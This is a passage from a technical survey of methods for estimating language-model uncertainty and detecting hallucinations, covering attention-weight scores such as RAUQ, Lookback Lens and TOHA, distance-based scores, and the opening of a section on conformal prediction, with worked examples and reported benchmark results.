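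## Attention weights as a signal of uncertainty

Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The model computes them as it writes, so using them does not require the backward pass that gradient methods need after the model has answered. Several research groups have found that these weights differ between right and wrong answers.

An attention head gives every token three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To process token i, the head compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each token up to and including i, then converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

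aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in each vector. If the scaled products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers say that token i "attends" to token j when aᵢⱼ is large. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token.

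Uncertainty methods use attention weights in three ways. Some look for signs of error in the weights themselves, some use the weights to decide how much each token's probability should count, and some use them to carry uncertainty about an early token over to later tokens that depend on it.

### Attention as the signal itself

The simplest measure, AttentionScore, is based on how much each token attends to itself. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, define it for a layer with H heads and a text of T tokens as

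AttentionScore = (1/HT) Σ ln aᵢᵢ, summed over all heads and tokens.

Yeats and colleagues associate hallucinations with higher scores, whereas Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, associate them with lower ones. The score also varies with answer length, since later tokens divide their attention among more positions.

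Yeats and colleagues tested the score by giving Llama 3.1 8B ready-made answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts. For the most inaccurate answers, the AUROC was 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting. It fell to 0.60 when they mixed the three subjects, because the score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. These figures are optimistic, since each comes from whichever layer did best. For incoherent answers, which repeated a sentence with a different number each time, the AUROC was 0.08, meaning they nearly always scored as more reliable than correct answers.

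Lookback Lens is designed for prompts that contain the relevant facts, such as an article to summarize. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suppose that a model inventing a detail attends less to the article and more to its own recent text. For each head and each new token, they compute

lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new),

where A_context is the average weight on a prompt token and A_new the average weight on a generated token. Suppose 100 prompt tokens share 0.8 of the attention and ten generated tokens share 0.2. The averages are 0.008 and 0.020, so the ratio is only 0.29 even though most of the attention goes to the prompt. A logistic regression trained on labelled text combines the ratios from all heads into a probability that a passage is supported.

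Chuang and colleagues trained this classifier on Llama 2 7B's answers to questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. When the passages to judge were marked in advance, the classifier's AUROC was 0.91 on other questions and 0.85 on summaries. When it had to judge every stretch of eight tokens, which is more realistic, its AUROC was 0.87 on questions and 0.66 on summaries. The AUROC of classifiers trained on hidden states fell further, from 0.97 to 0.58 at best.

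Binkowski and colleagues also tested Lookback Lens on trivia questions, where the prompt supplies no facts to look up. Its AUROC was still between 0.81 and 0.87 on four models, so the classifier must be detecting something besides a failure to use the supplied text.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method that measures how closely an answer is tied to its prompt. TOHA sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. It then connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens, using the links with the smallest total length. The score for one attention head is that total divided by the number of answer tokens.

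Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first token gives a weight of 0.7 to a word in the prompt, the second token gives 0.6 to the first token, and no other weight exceeds 0.2. The distances are 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is their average, 0.35. If the first token's largest weight on the prompt were 0.2 instead, the distances would be 0.8 and 0.4 and the score would rise to 0.6.

TOHA averages the scores of up to ten heads, which it chooses using a small set of labelled answers. Across five tasks with Mistral 7B, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on reading-comprehension questions, while AttentionScore's stayed between 0.49 and 0.60. Many of the chosen heads are copying heads, which match the current text to an earlier passage and help the model repeat what came next. When there is no match, they attend to the first token, which may explain why their weights change when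 an answer isn't in the prompt. On conversational questions, using only the four strongest copying heads, without any labelled answers, lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.89 with Llama 2 7B and from 0.89 to 0.77 with Mistral 7B.

The first token often receives much attention regardless of its meaning, making it an "attention sink". Binkowski and colleagues measure how strongly each token acts as a sink by averaging the attention it receives from later tokens. Their method, SinkProbe, trains a logistic regression on the largest of these averages in each head. It had the best AUROC among seven attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and question set, though usually by about 1% or less. They also show that the eigenvalues used as features in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) equal a token's sink score minus its attention to itself.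 Methods with different mathematics may therefore be measuring much the same concentration of attention, which would explain their similar results.

### Divergence from uniform attention

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures concentration directly, by comparing each head's weights with an even spread over the T available tokens. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, which in this case simplifies to

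D = ln T + Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ.

If an attention head gives four tokens weights of 0.25 each, D is 0. If it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, D is 0.45. The program averages D over the answer for each head, and a logistic regression trained on graded answers combines the averages. The table shows the resulting AUROCs.

| Question set | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
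| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These are strong results for a single run of the model, but it is less clear what the classifier has learned. Van Dijk suggests that attention spreads out when a model lacks knowledge, but can also concentrate on misleading tokens when a model is confidently wrong. In the experiments, extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers. The classifier learns a separate coefficient for each head, so it can use either pattern. In one test on TriviaQA, the prompt tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer tokens, so part of the signal concerns the question and is present before the model answers.

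Answer length also accounts for some of the signal. On TriviaQA with Llama, ranking answers by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.64, with longer answers more likely to be wrong. Van Dijk also reports beating TOHA on HotpotQA, 0.78 to 0.71, but took TOHA's figure from Bazarova and colleagues, who used an earlier version of Mistral 7B. In every test, the classifier was trained and evaluated on the same question set, and no head was selected on all four sets.

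### Weighting the token probabilities

To keep perplexity from hiding a single doubtful token, Lin and colleagues weight the tokens by attention in a method called contextualized sequence likelihood. As Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, describe it, the program asks the model to verify its own answer and records how much attention each answer token receives as the model predicts "Y" or "N". These amounts become the weights in a weighted average of the token log-probabilities:

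score = −Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

In the earlier example of a twenty-token sentence with one doubtful date, giving the date half the total weight raises the perplexity from 1.13 to 3.2.

The method depends on choosing suitable attention heads, and Li and colleagues object that this requires a large validation set from the same domain, perhaps 1,000 examples. The method also misses confident errors, such as the one about the Great Wall, because it can only detect uncertainty that is reflected in the token probabilities.

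### Carrying doubt from one token to the next

Suppose a model guesses that a painter was born in 1868 and adds that the painter turned 32 in 1900. The model may give "1868" a probability of 0.1 but "32" a probability near 1, because the age follows from the birth year by arithmetic. The probability of "32" is conditional on the guess, so it makes the age look much more certain than it is.

Focus, a 2023 method, corrects for this by using attention to pass uncertainty from earlier tokens to those that depend on them. It relies mainly on token probabilities and entropy, and it treats keywords and named entities specially.

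Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. By the time such a model reaches its answer, the reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be. Its probability is then close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. They want the probability of the answer given only the question, which is a sum over every possible line of reasoning r:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | r, question) P(r | question).

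There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up all their probabilities, so the method selects the few tokens that matter most. It starts from the answer and finds up to three earlier tokens that receive the most attention, then repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the question, forming an "attention chain". To keep attention from going mostly to neighbouring or empty tokens, the method reduces the weights on the last ten tokens and ignores the first one. It keeps at most ten tokens from the chain, replaces them one at a time with alternatives with a probability above 0.01, and adds up the probabilities of the resulting versions, about seven on average.

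Averaged over nine models, attention chains had a calibration error of 0.336 on school arithmetic and 0.258 on competition mathematics, compared with 0.500 on both for the probability of the whole response. But their AUROC was also lower, at 0.613 compared with 0.667 on arithmetic and 0.695 compared with 0.790 on competition mathematics. Wrong solutions tended to be longer, which helped the probability of the whole response distinguish them from correct ones. The calibration results are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that half the answers were right, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would have had no calibration error. When they skipped the attention step and chose tokens only by their similarity to the answer, the AUROC on three small models fell by just 0.010 to 0.018.

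### RAUQ step by step

RAUQ ("recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification") also carries uncertainty forward, but only from each token to the next. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues based it on a pattern they noticed in Llama 3.1 8B (*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, 2026). When they asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, the model answered a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 gave the preceding token a high weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. They suggest that when a model hallucinates, it relies less on the immediate context and more on general patterns of what usually comes next.

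In each layer, the program selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the whole answer. Let pᵢ be the probability of token i and aᵢ the selected head's weight from token i to the token before it. The confidence cᵢ is

c₁ = p₁ and cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁ for later tokens.

The setting α determines how much the token's own probability counts. For a layer's uncertainty, the program averages the negative logarithms of these confidences:

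u = −(1/N) Σ ln cᵢ.

The final score is the largest u among the layers in the middle third of the network, which for Llama 3.1 8B means layers 10 to 22.

Suppose α = 0.2, the first token has a confidence of 0.9, and the second has a probability of 0.7. If the attention weight is 0.6, the second token's confidence is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.572. If the weight is 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.212. Suppose also that the third token has a probability of 0.95 and an attention weight of 0.6 in both cases.

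| | Attention stays at 0.6 | Attention drops to 0.1 at the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first token | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Confidence in the second token | 0.572 | 0.212 |
| Confidence in the third token | 0.465 | 0.292 |
| Uncertainty for the layer | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Perplexity is 1.19 in both cases because the token probabilities are the same. The RAUQ uncertainty score doubles with the drop in attention, partly because uncertainty carries over from the second token to the third. This effect fades quickly. Each additional token with a weight of 0.6 multiplies the difference between the two columns by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so less than 3% of it remains after five tokens. If the painter's age came a dozen words after the guessed birth year, almost none of the uncertainty would carry over to it.

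RAUQ's confidences do not estimate the probability that an answer is correct. For example, in a long answer where every token has a probability of 1 and an attention weight of 0.6, the confidence settles at 0.38. The score for a one-token answer is −ln p₁, which includes no attention weight.

### Tests of RAUQ

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on nine models and twelve datasets, seven for question answering, three for summarization and two for translation. The table gives the mean PRR over all twelve datasets for the four models in their main comparison. These PRRs use only the first half of the rejection curve, so they aren't comparable with PRRs that use more of it.

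| Model | RAUQ | Perplexity | Sequence probability | Focus | Semantic entropy | AttentionScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.230 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.291 | 0.264 | 0.240 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.357 | 0.392 | 0.257 | 0.087 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.301 | 0.278 | 0.268 | 0.094 |

RAUQ had the best average on all four models, but perplexity was close behind on Qwen. Averaged over the tasks and the four models, RAUQ's AUROC was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity. RAUQ did especially well on translation. From German to English with Llama, its PRR was 0.509, compared with 0.416 for perplexity. On trivia questions with the same model, RAUQ's PRR was 0.522, below 0.527 for sequence probability and 0.583 for the degree measure, which compares sampled answers. With Qwen on TruthfulQA, RAUQ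 was no better than random rejection.

Computing the RAUQ score added 0.3% to the time Llama needed to produce an answer, while the sampling methods added between 425% and 820%. This small overhead is the strongest argument for RAUQ, provided that the user has access to the attention weights. Binkowski and colleagues warn, however, that methods using complete attention matrices would need specialized code to run efficiently.

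Like most other scores, RAUQ has trouble with common misconceptions, which made up most of the wrong TruthfulQA answers that it rated as reliable.

### How much attention contributes

The table suggests that attention alone is a poor guide to uncertainty, so Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to improve AttentionScore with parts of their own method, RAUQ. On Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the prompt tokens raised its mean PRR from 0.069 to 0.101, and selecting one head per layer raised it to 0.144. The full method, which also uses token probabilities and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens, reached 0.413. Perplexity scored 0.370 without attention weights, so most of RAUQ's performance could come from the probabilities.

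However, attention weights do improve the estimate. Without them, the recurrence formula had a PRR of only 0.330, because it passed the same share of confidence forward at every token. Attention without recurrence had a PRR of 0.388. The two work best together, improving on the PRR of perplexity by 0.043.

Attention matters less for instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow users' requests. For these models, Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9 and replace each token's probability with a measure based on its entropy. If we change only α in the worked example, a drop in attention from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the second token's confidence only from 0.684 to 0.639. On two instruction-tuned models, RAUQ's mean PRR was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for plain token entropy. AttentionScore, which did badly on most tasks, was the best method for these models' summaries.

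These results bear on a long-running dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Critics point out that a weight alone doesn't determine a token's influence. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. Different weights can also produce the same output, for example when two tokens have identical value vectors. Defenders reply that the weights are still part of the computation and can carry useful information about it.

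An uncertainty score can work however this dispute is resolved, because it only requires attention weights that change when answers are wrong. The dispute matters more for researchers' explanations of their scores. Lookback Lens, for instance, treats attention to the prompt as a sign that the model is using the prompt. Binkowski and colleagues found that their classifier relied mainly on attention sinks with large value vectors, even though it received only the attention weights. This suggests that the useful weights tend to be those that affect the output, but the pattern didn't hold in every layer, and Binkowski and colleagues don't claim that sinks cause hallucinations.

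Vazhentsev and colleagues also replaced RAUQ's attention weights with integrated gradients, which measure a component's influence by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral starting point to its actual value. The mean PRR on seven datasets fell from 0.444 to 0.440, so RAUQ doesn't need attention weights in particular. They may serve as a low-compute estimate of how strongly a token depends on the previous one, though the experiment doesn't show that either measure captures this dependence correctly.

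### Transfer to new tasks and models

The best results from attention weights usually come from classifiers trained on graded answers, but these classifiers often fail on unfamiliar tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared several of them with RAUQ on ten datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, Lookback Lens had a mean PRR of 0.495 and TAD, a similar method, had 0.538, both better than RAUQ's 0.432. When they trained on the other nine datasets, Lookback Lens fell to 0.166 and TAD to 0.220. RAUQ has no classifier to train, so its result was unchanged. TOHA, which uses labelled answers only to choose attention heads, kept most of its accuracy when Bazarova and colleagues moved it between two sets of news summaries.

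Transfer between models is harder because heads in the same position in two networks can have different functions. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04. One head in layer 30 had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. A classifier that relied on that head in one model would not work on the other.

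To apply a classifier trained on Llama 2 7B to the 13B version, Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's 1,024 lookback ratios from the larger model's 1,600. The classifier then had an AUROC of 0.806 on the larger model's answers to questions, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the larger model.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead designed a neural network, LEMON, that is largely insensitive to the order of heads and layers. They trained it on labelled answers from several models and applied it to a new model without further labels. In tests on 16 models and six datasets, LEMON's AUROC on unseen models was up to 0.14 higher than the best alternative's, and it added less than 8% overhead to generating an answer.

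## Distance from training examples

Distance methods store a model's hidden states for known examples and treat an answer as doubtful if its own hidden state lies far from them. These methods are based on the idea that a network works best on material similar to its training data. If the network gives similar texts nearby hidden states, an unusual hidden state should indicate unfamiliar material and a higher risk of error.

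### The Mahalanobis distance and its variants

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but examples usually vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let μ be the average of the example vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. A new hidden state h then has the score

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose the vectors have two independent entries, with centre (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre, but their scores are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4. (These are squared distances, although papers on language models usually drop the word "squared".) If the examples follow a Gaussian distribution, the probability density is about 4.5 times higher at (2, 0) than at (0, 2). Researchers therefore call these scores density-based.

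To apply the formula to text, a program needs one vector per text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the final-layer hidden states over the tokens of the input, and do the same for the output. They also use a relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad collection of general text:

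RMD(h) = MD(h) − MD₀(h).

Suppose the general text has the same centre but a variance of 4 in both directions. The point (6, 0) has a plain score of 9, and (0, 2) has a plain score of 4. Subtracting their scores under general text gives relative scores of 9 − 9 = 0 and 4 − 1 = 3, so (0, 2) now ranks as the more unusual point. General text varies as much as the domain does in the first direction, and the subtraction removes this variation because it isn't specific to the domain.

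Robust density estimation limits the effect of outliers in the reference set. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes a method that reduces the dimension of the hidden states, then computes the covariance from the subset of examples that gives it the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact subset. Suppose nine examples have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a tenth lies at 10. All ten have a mean of 1 and a variance of 9.9, so the squared distance of a new point at 4 from the mean, divided by the variance, is only 0.9. Leaving out the tenth example raises it to 16.

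A single centre can still describe the examples poorly. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the hidden states of a translation model form several clusters. If half the examples were clustered around (−10, 0) and half around (10, 0), their centre would be (0, 0), and a point there would have a distance of 0 even though no example is near it.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem because they compare a new case only with the examples closest to it. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested one such method, kNNGuard, on answers to questions about a passage. It stores 50 answers that the passage supports and 50 that it doesn't. In each of nine layers, it finds the 13 stored examples whose last-token hidden states are closest to the new one and takes a weighted vote:

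s = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ),

where dᵢ is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and yᵢ is 1 for an unsupported answer and 0 for a supported one. With just three neighbours, a supported one at distance 0.1 and unsupported ones at 0.2 and 0.4, the score is 7.5/17.5 = 0.43. Doubling all three distances would leave it unchanged. The vote therefore shows which group a case resembles more, and gives no warning if the case is far from both.

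With short reference examples, kNNGuard's AUROC fell from 0.995 on inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.598 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens for Qwen3.5 4B, and from 0.992 to 0.513 for Gemma 4. Ronchetti attributes much of the drop to hidden states shifting as texts get longer, which moves even well-supported answers away from the stored ones. A change of source may also account for part of the drop, because the short examples all came from one of the benchmark's six source datasets. Longer reference examples raised the average AUROC to 0.853 for medium-length inputs but only to 0.607 for the longest.

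*ASK-NN* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour test to compare the hidden states of an answer's tokens with those of the prompt's tokens, so it needs no stored examples. This tests whether the answer fits the prompt, not whether the model was trained on similar material.

### Unfamiliar texts and bad answers

Ren and colleagues tested their distances on a model they had fine-tuned to summarize BBC articles. The task was to separate BBC articles from other texts, so the AUROC measures how well a method detects unfamiliar material, not errors. The relative distance of the output scored 0.958 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 0.998 on Reddit stories, while perplexity scored 0.424 and 0.909. Some of the unfamiliar articles did lead to useless output, such as "All images are copyrighted", a common "summary" of CNN articles.

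They then asked people to rate 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each score matched the ratings. This rank correlation is 0 when the orderings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
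| Regression on perplexity and both distances | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Distance could barely distinguish good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones. It did well on the mixed set largely because it identified datasets on which the model did badly as a whole. This is still useful because perplexity is less reliable on unfamiliar text; its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.068 on chat dialogues. But most users of a general-purpose model need to know which of two ordinary questions it got wrong, and the BBC results are closer to that situation.

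### Distances for each token and layer

Averaging the hidden states of a whole answer can hide unusual tokens. In the two-dimensional example, tokens at (0, 2) and (0, −2) each have a squared distance of 4, but their average is exactly at the centre. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, therefore compute a distance for every token first and average afterwards. For layer l and an answer of N tokens, the score is

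u_l = (1/N) Σ MD_l(tᵢ), summed over the tokens t₁, …, t_N.

Each layer has its own centre and covariance, computed from the tokens of the model's correct answers to a set of training questions or, for longer texts, of answers that scored above a quality threshold.

A model with 32 layers gives 32 such scores per answer, many of them strongly correlated. Principal component analysis reduces them to ten numbers, which a linear regression combines to predict the answer's quality. The regression is trained on questions not used to set the centres. One version adds the sequence probability as an eleventh input.

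Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, three for summarization and eight for question answering. Scores that used one averaged vector per answer were mostly no better than random rejection. Token-level distances did better on all but one dataset, usually with hidden states from the middle layers. The table shows PRRs for Llama with the relative distance. SAPLMA is a small network trained directly on the hidden states.

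| Dataset | Sequence probability | Degree (sampled answers) | SAPLMA | Distances and regression | Distances, regression and sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.162 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.156 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.420 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.446 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
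| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.380 | 0.357 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The distances helped most with long answers and multiple-choice questions. On summaries of BBC articles, ranking by sequence probability was worse than random, with a PRR of −0.343, while ranking by the distances had a PRR of 0.389. On TriviaQA, which most resembles the painter question, the distances alone did much worse than sequence probability, and adding them to sequence probability raised the PRR by only 0.015. The full method added 5–8% to the time needed to produce an answer, compared with at least 315% for methods that sample several answers.

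### How much comes from the labels

The method uses grades twice, first to select the answers from which the centre is computed. Without that filter, the PRR on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA was 0.2 to 0.3 lower, a large part of the method's PRR on either dataset. So the useful quantity is distance from answers that the model got right, rather than from familiar material in general.

The graded answers also train the regression, which can give a layer's distance a negative coefficient, so that a large distance in that layer counts in favour of an answer. The final score predicts quality from the distances and need not follow the original premise. On most datasets, training on 200 to 500 graded answers worked nearly as well as training on 2,000 to 5,000.

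To test how far the learned relation carries over to a new dataset, Vazhentsev and colleagues held out one dataset and trained on 400 questions from each of the others. The PRR of the version with sequence probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA and from 0.575 to 0.304 on MedQUAD. Both scores were lower than those of sequence probability alone. SAPLMA's PRR fell further, to 0.009 on TruthfulQA and 0.129 on MedQUAD.

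A hybrid version performed better. It ranks answers close to the training examples by sequence probability alone and uses the distance-based score only for the others. On TruthfulQA and MedQUAD it was within 0.01 of plain sequence probability, which suggests that the distances contributed little there. On MMLU, however, it reached 0.770, compared with 0.405 for sequence probability, although its training data contained no multiple-choice questions. This is the best evidence that some of the signal is general, but it comes from one dataset.

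Hidden states may also duplicate information from simpler signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined all the output-side information they could get into one baseline. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

### Unfamiliarity and epistemic uncertainty

Ren and colleagues interpret distance as epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that a model lacks knowledge where it lacks training data. Measuring this uncertainty properly would require stored examples that represent the training data, which is rarely public. Vazhentsev and colleagues add that access to this data would not solve the problem, because a model may do badly even on text it trained on.

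One test has used a real training corpus. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often short word sequences from questions and answers occur in 1.3 trillion tokens of training text for the RedPajama-INCITE models. The counts alone were weak predictors of hallucination, but combining them with token probabilities improved detection somewhat. They include only exact matches, so a fact that the corpus states in other words would look unfamiliar.

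Grünefeld and colleagues reject the link between distance and epistemic uncertainty in principle, because plausible networks may agree about a distant input. Their example is a linear classifier. Suppose p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), the training inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the data is consistent with any w between 1 and 2. At x = 1, the squared distance is 1 and the plausible predictions range from 0.73 to 0.88. At x = 10, the squared distance is 100, but every plausible prediction is above 0.9999.

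The calculation is right, but it isn't a reason to trust the classifier at x = 10. The networks agree there because they all use the same logistic curve, and there are no training examples that far out to test whether the curve still holds. Distance from the training examples can reveal this kind of risk when disagreement among networks cannot. It is better to treat distance and disagreement as separate quantities than to use one to estimate the other.

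Kang and colleagues describe a method that measures distance from an ideal model instead of from other questions. It bounds epistemic uncertainty by the gap between the model's hidden state and the one the ideal model would have for the same question. The ideal model is not available, so the method approximates the gap using a few interpretable features.

Distance fails even as a measure of unfamiliarity when the hidden states don't record the relevant difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC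 by more than 0.10 on average, but the best directions differed between kinds of unfamiliar image. Language models learn from far more varied data, so the dog example may not carry over to them. But irrelevant directions also cause errors in language models, as the effect of text length on kNNGuard shows.

### The minor painter's birth year

The question about the painter has the same form as thousands of others the model can answer. Only the name is unfamiliar, and the answer is an ordinary year. Whether the hidden state looks unusual depends on what happens inside the model when it has nothing to recall.

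In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". They blocked attention from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated, meaning that it came from something the model had learned about the person, if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers. They classed the other wrong answers as unassociated. For example, "Chicago" is an associated answer for Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, while an invented birthplace for the obscure Brenda Johnston is unassociated.

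In layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, the last-token hidden states of unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one another, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers. These guesses about obscure people cluster because little information about the person reaches the last token, so the hidden states mainly reflect the prompt's wording. This clustering is a problem for distance methods. The guesses outnumbered the correct answers by two to one, so a centre fitted to all of Llama's answers would probably lie close to the guesses and give them low scores. That may be one reason Vazhentsev and colleagues had to fit their centres to correct answers only.

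A classifier trained on graded answers can learn where the cluster lies. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, one trained on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, so it would probably flag the guess about the painter. But using only the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page gave an AUROC of 0.87, so much of what the classifier detects may be the person's obscurity. If so, it would also assign high uncertainty to rare true facts, as Liew and colleagues' gradient score does.

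For associated errors, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.69, and token probability's was 0.49. The hidden states of these errors largely overlapped with those of correct answers, because the model was recalling something in both cases. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* gives a similar reason why density scores ranked near the bottom of its 46 methods: a false answer comes from the same model as the true ones and need not look unusual. The Great Wall answer is an error of this kind, so its hidden state should look as familiar as the Paris answer's.

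## Labelled examples and guaranteed error rates: conformal prediction

Distance methods use known examples to compute an uncertainty score, whereas conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a cutoff for a score from any method. It produces sets of answers with a guaranteed coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the correct answer. A system asked for President Bush's vice-president might return both Quayle and Cheney. If a user accepts an error rate of 10%, the sets will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the score is poor.

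### The threshold and the guarantee

The method starts from a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is higher when answer y seems less plausible for question x. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y. The program computes this score for the correct answer to each of n labelled questions, called the calibration set, and sorts the results. For an error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

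k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.92, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.08 to enter the set. The set for the capital of France contains only Paris. The set for the painter's birth year contains ten years with a probability of 0.10 each, and the set for the vice-president question contains two names. The set for the Moon question is as small as the one for the capital of France, but it contains only the Great Wall, which is wrong. Such an error is consistent with the guarantee, which is that no more than 10% of sets are wrong on average.

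The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration questions and the new question carries no information, so any of the 100 questions could equally well have been the new one. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives a short proof. If the 99 calibration scores are ranked together with the score of the new question's correct answer, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, and the correct answer is in the set. The proof doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model or the quality of the score.

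This 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. With a particular set of 99 questions, long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. If the calibration set is too small, the program has to include every possible answer. With eight questions, for example, k is 9, but there is no ninth score.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because a program can score every option. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on five sets of six-option questions, using the model Qwen3-8B and a target coverage of 90%. One score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), is the sum of an option's probability and the probabilities of all the more probable options. For three options with probabilities of 0.6,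 0.3 and 0.1, the APS scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.

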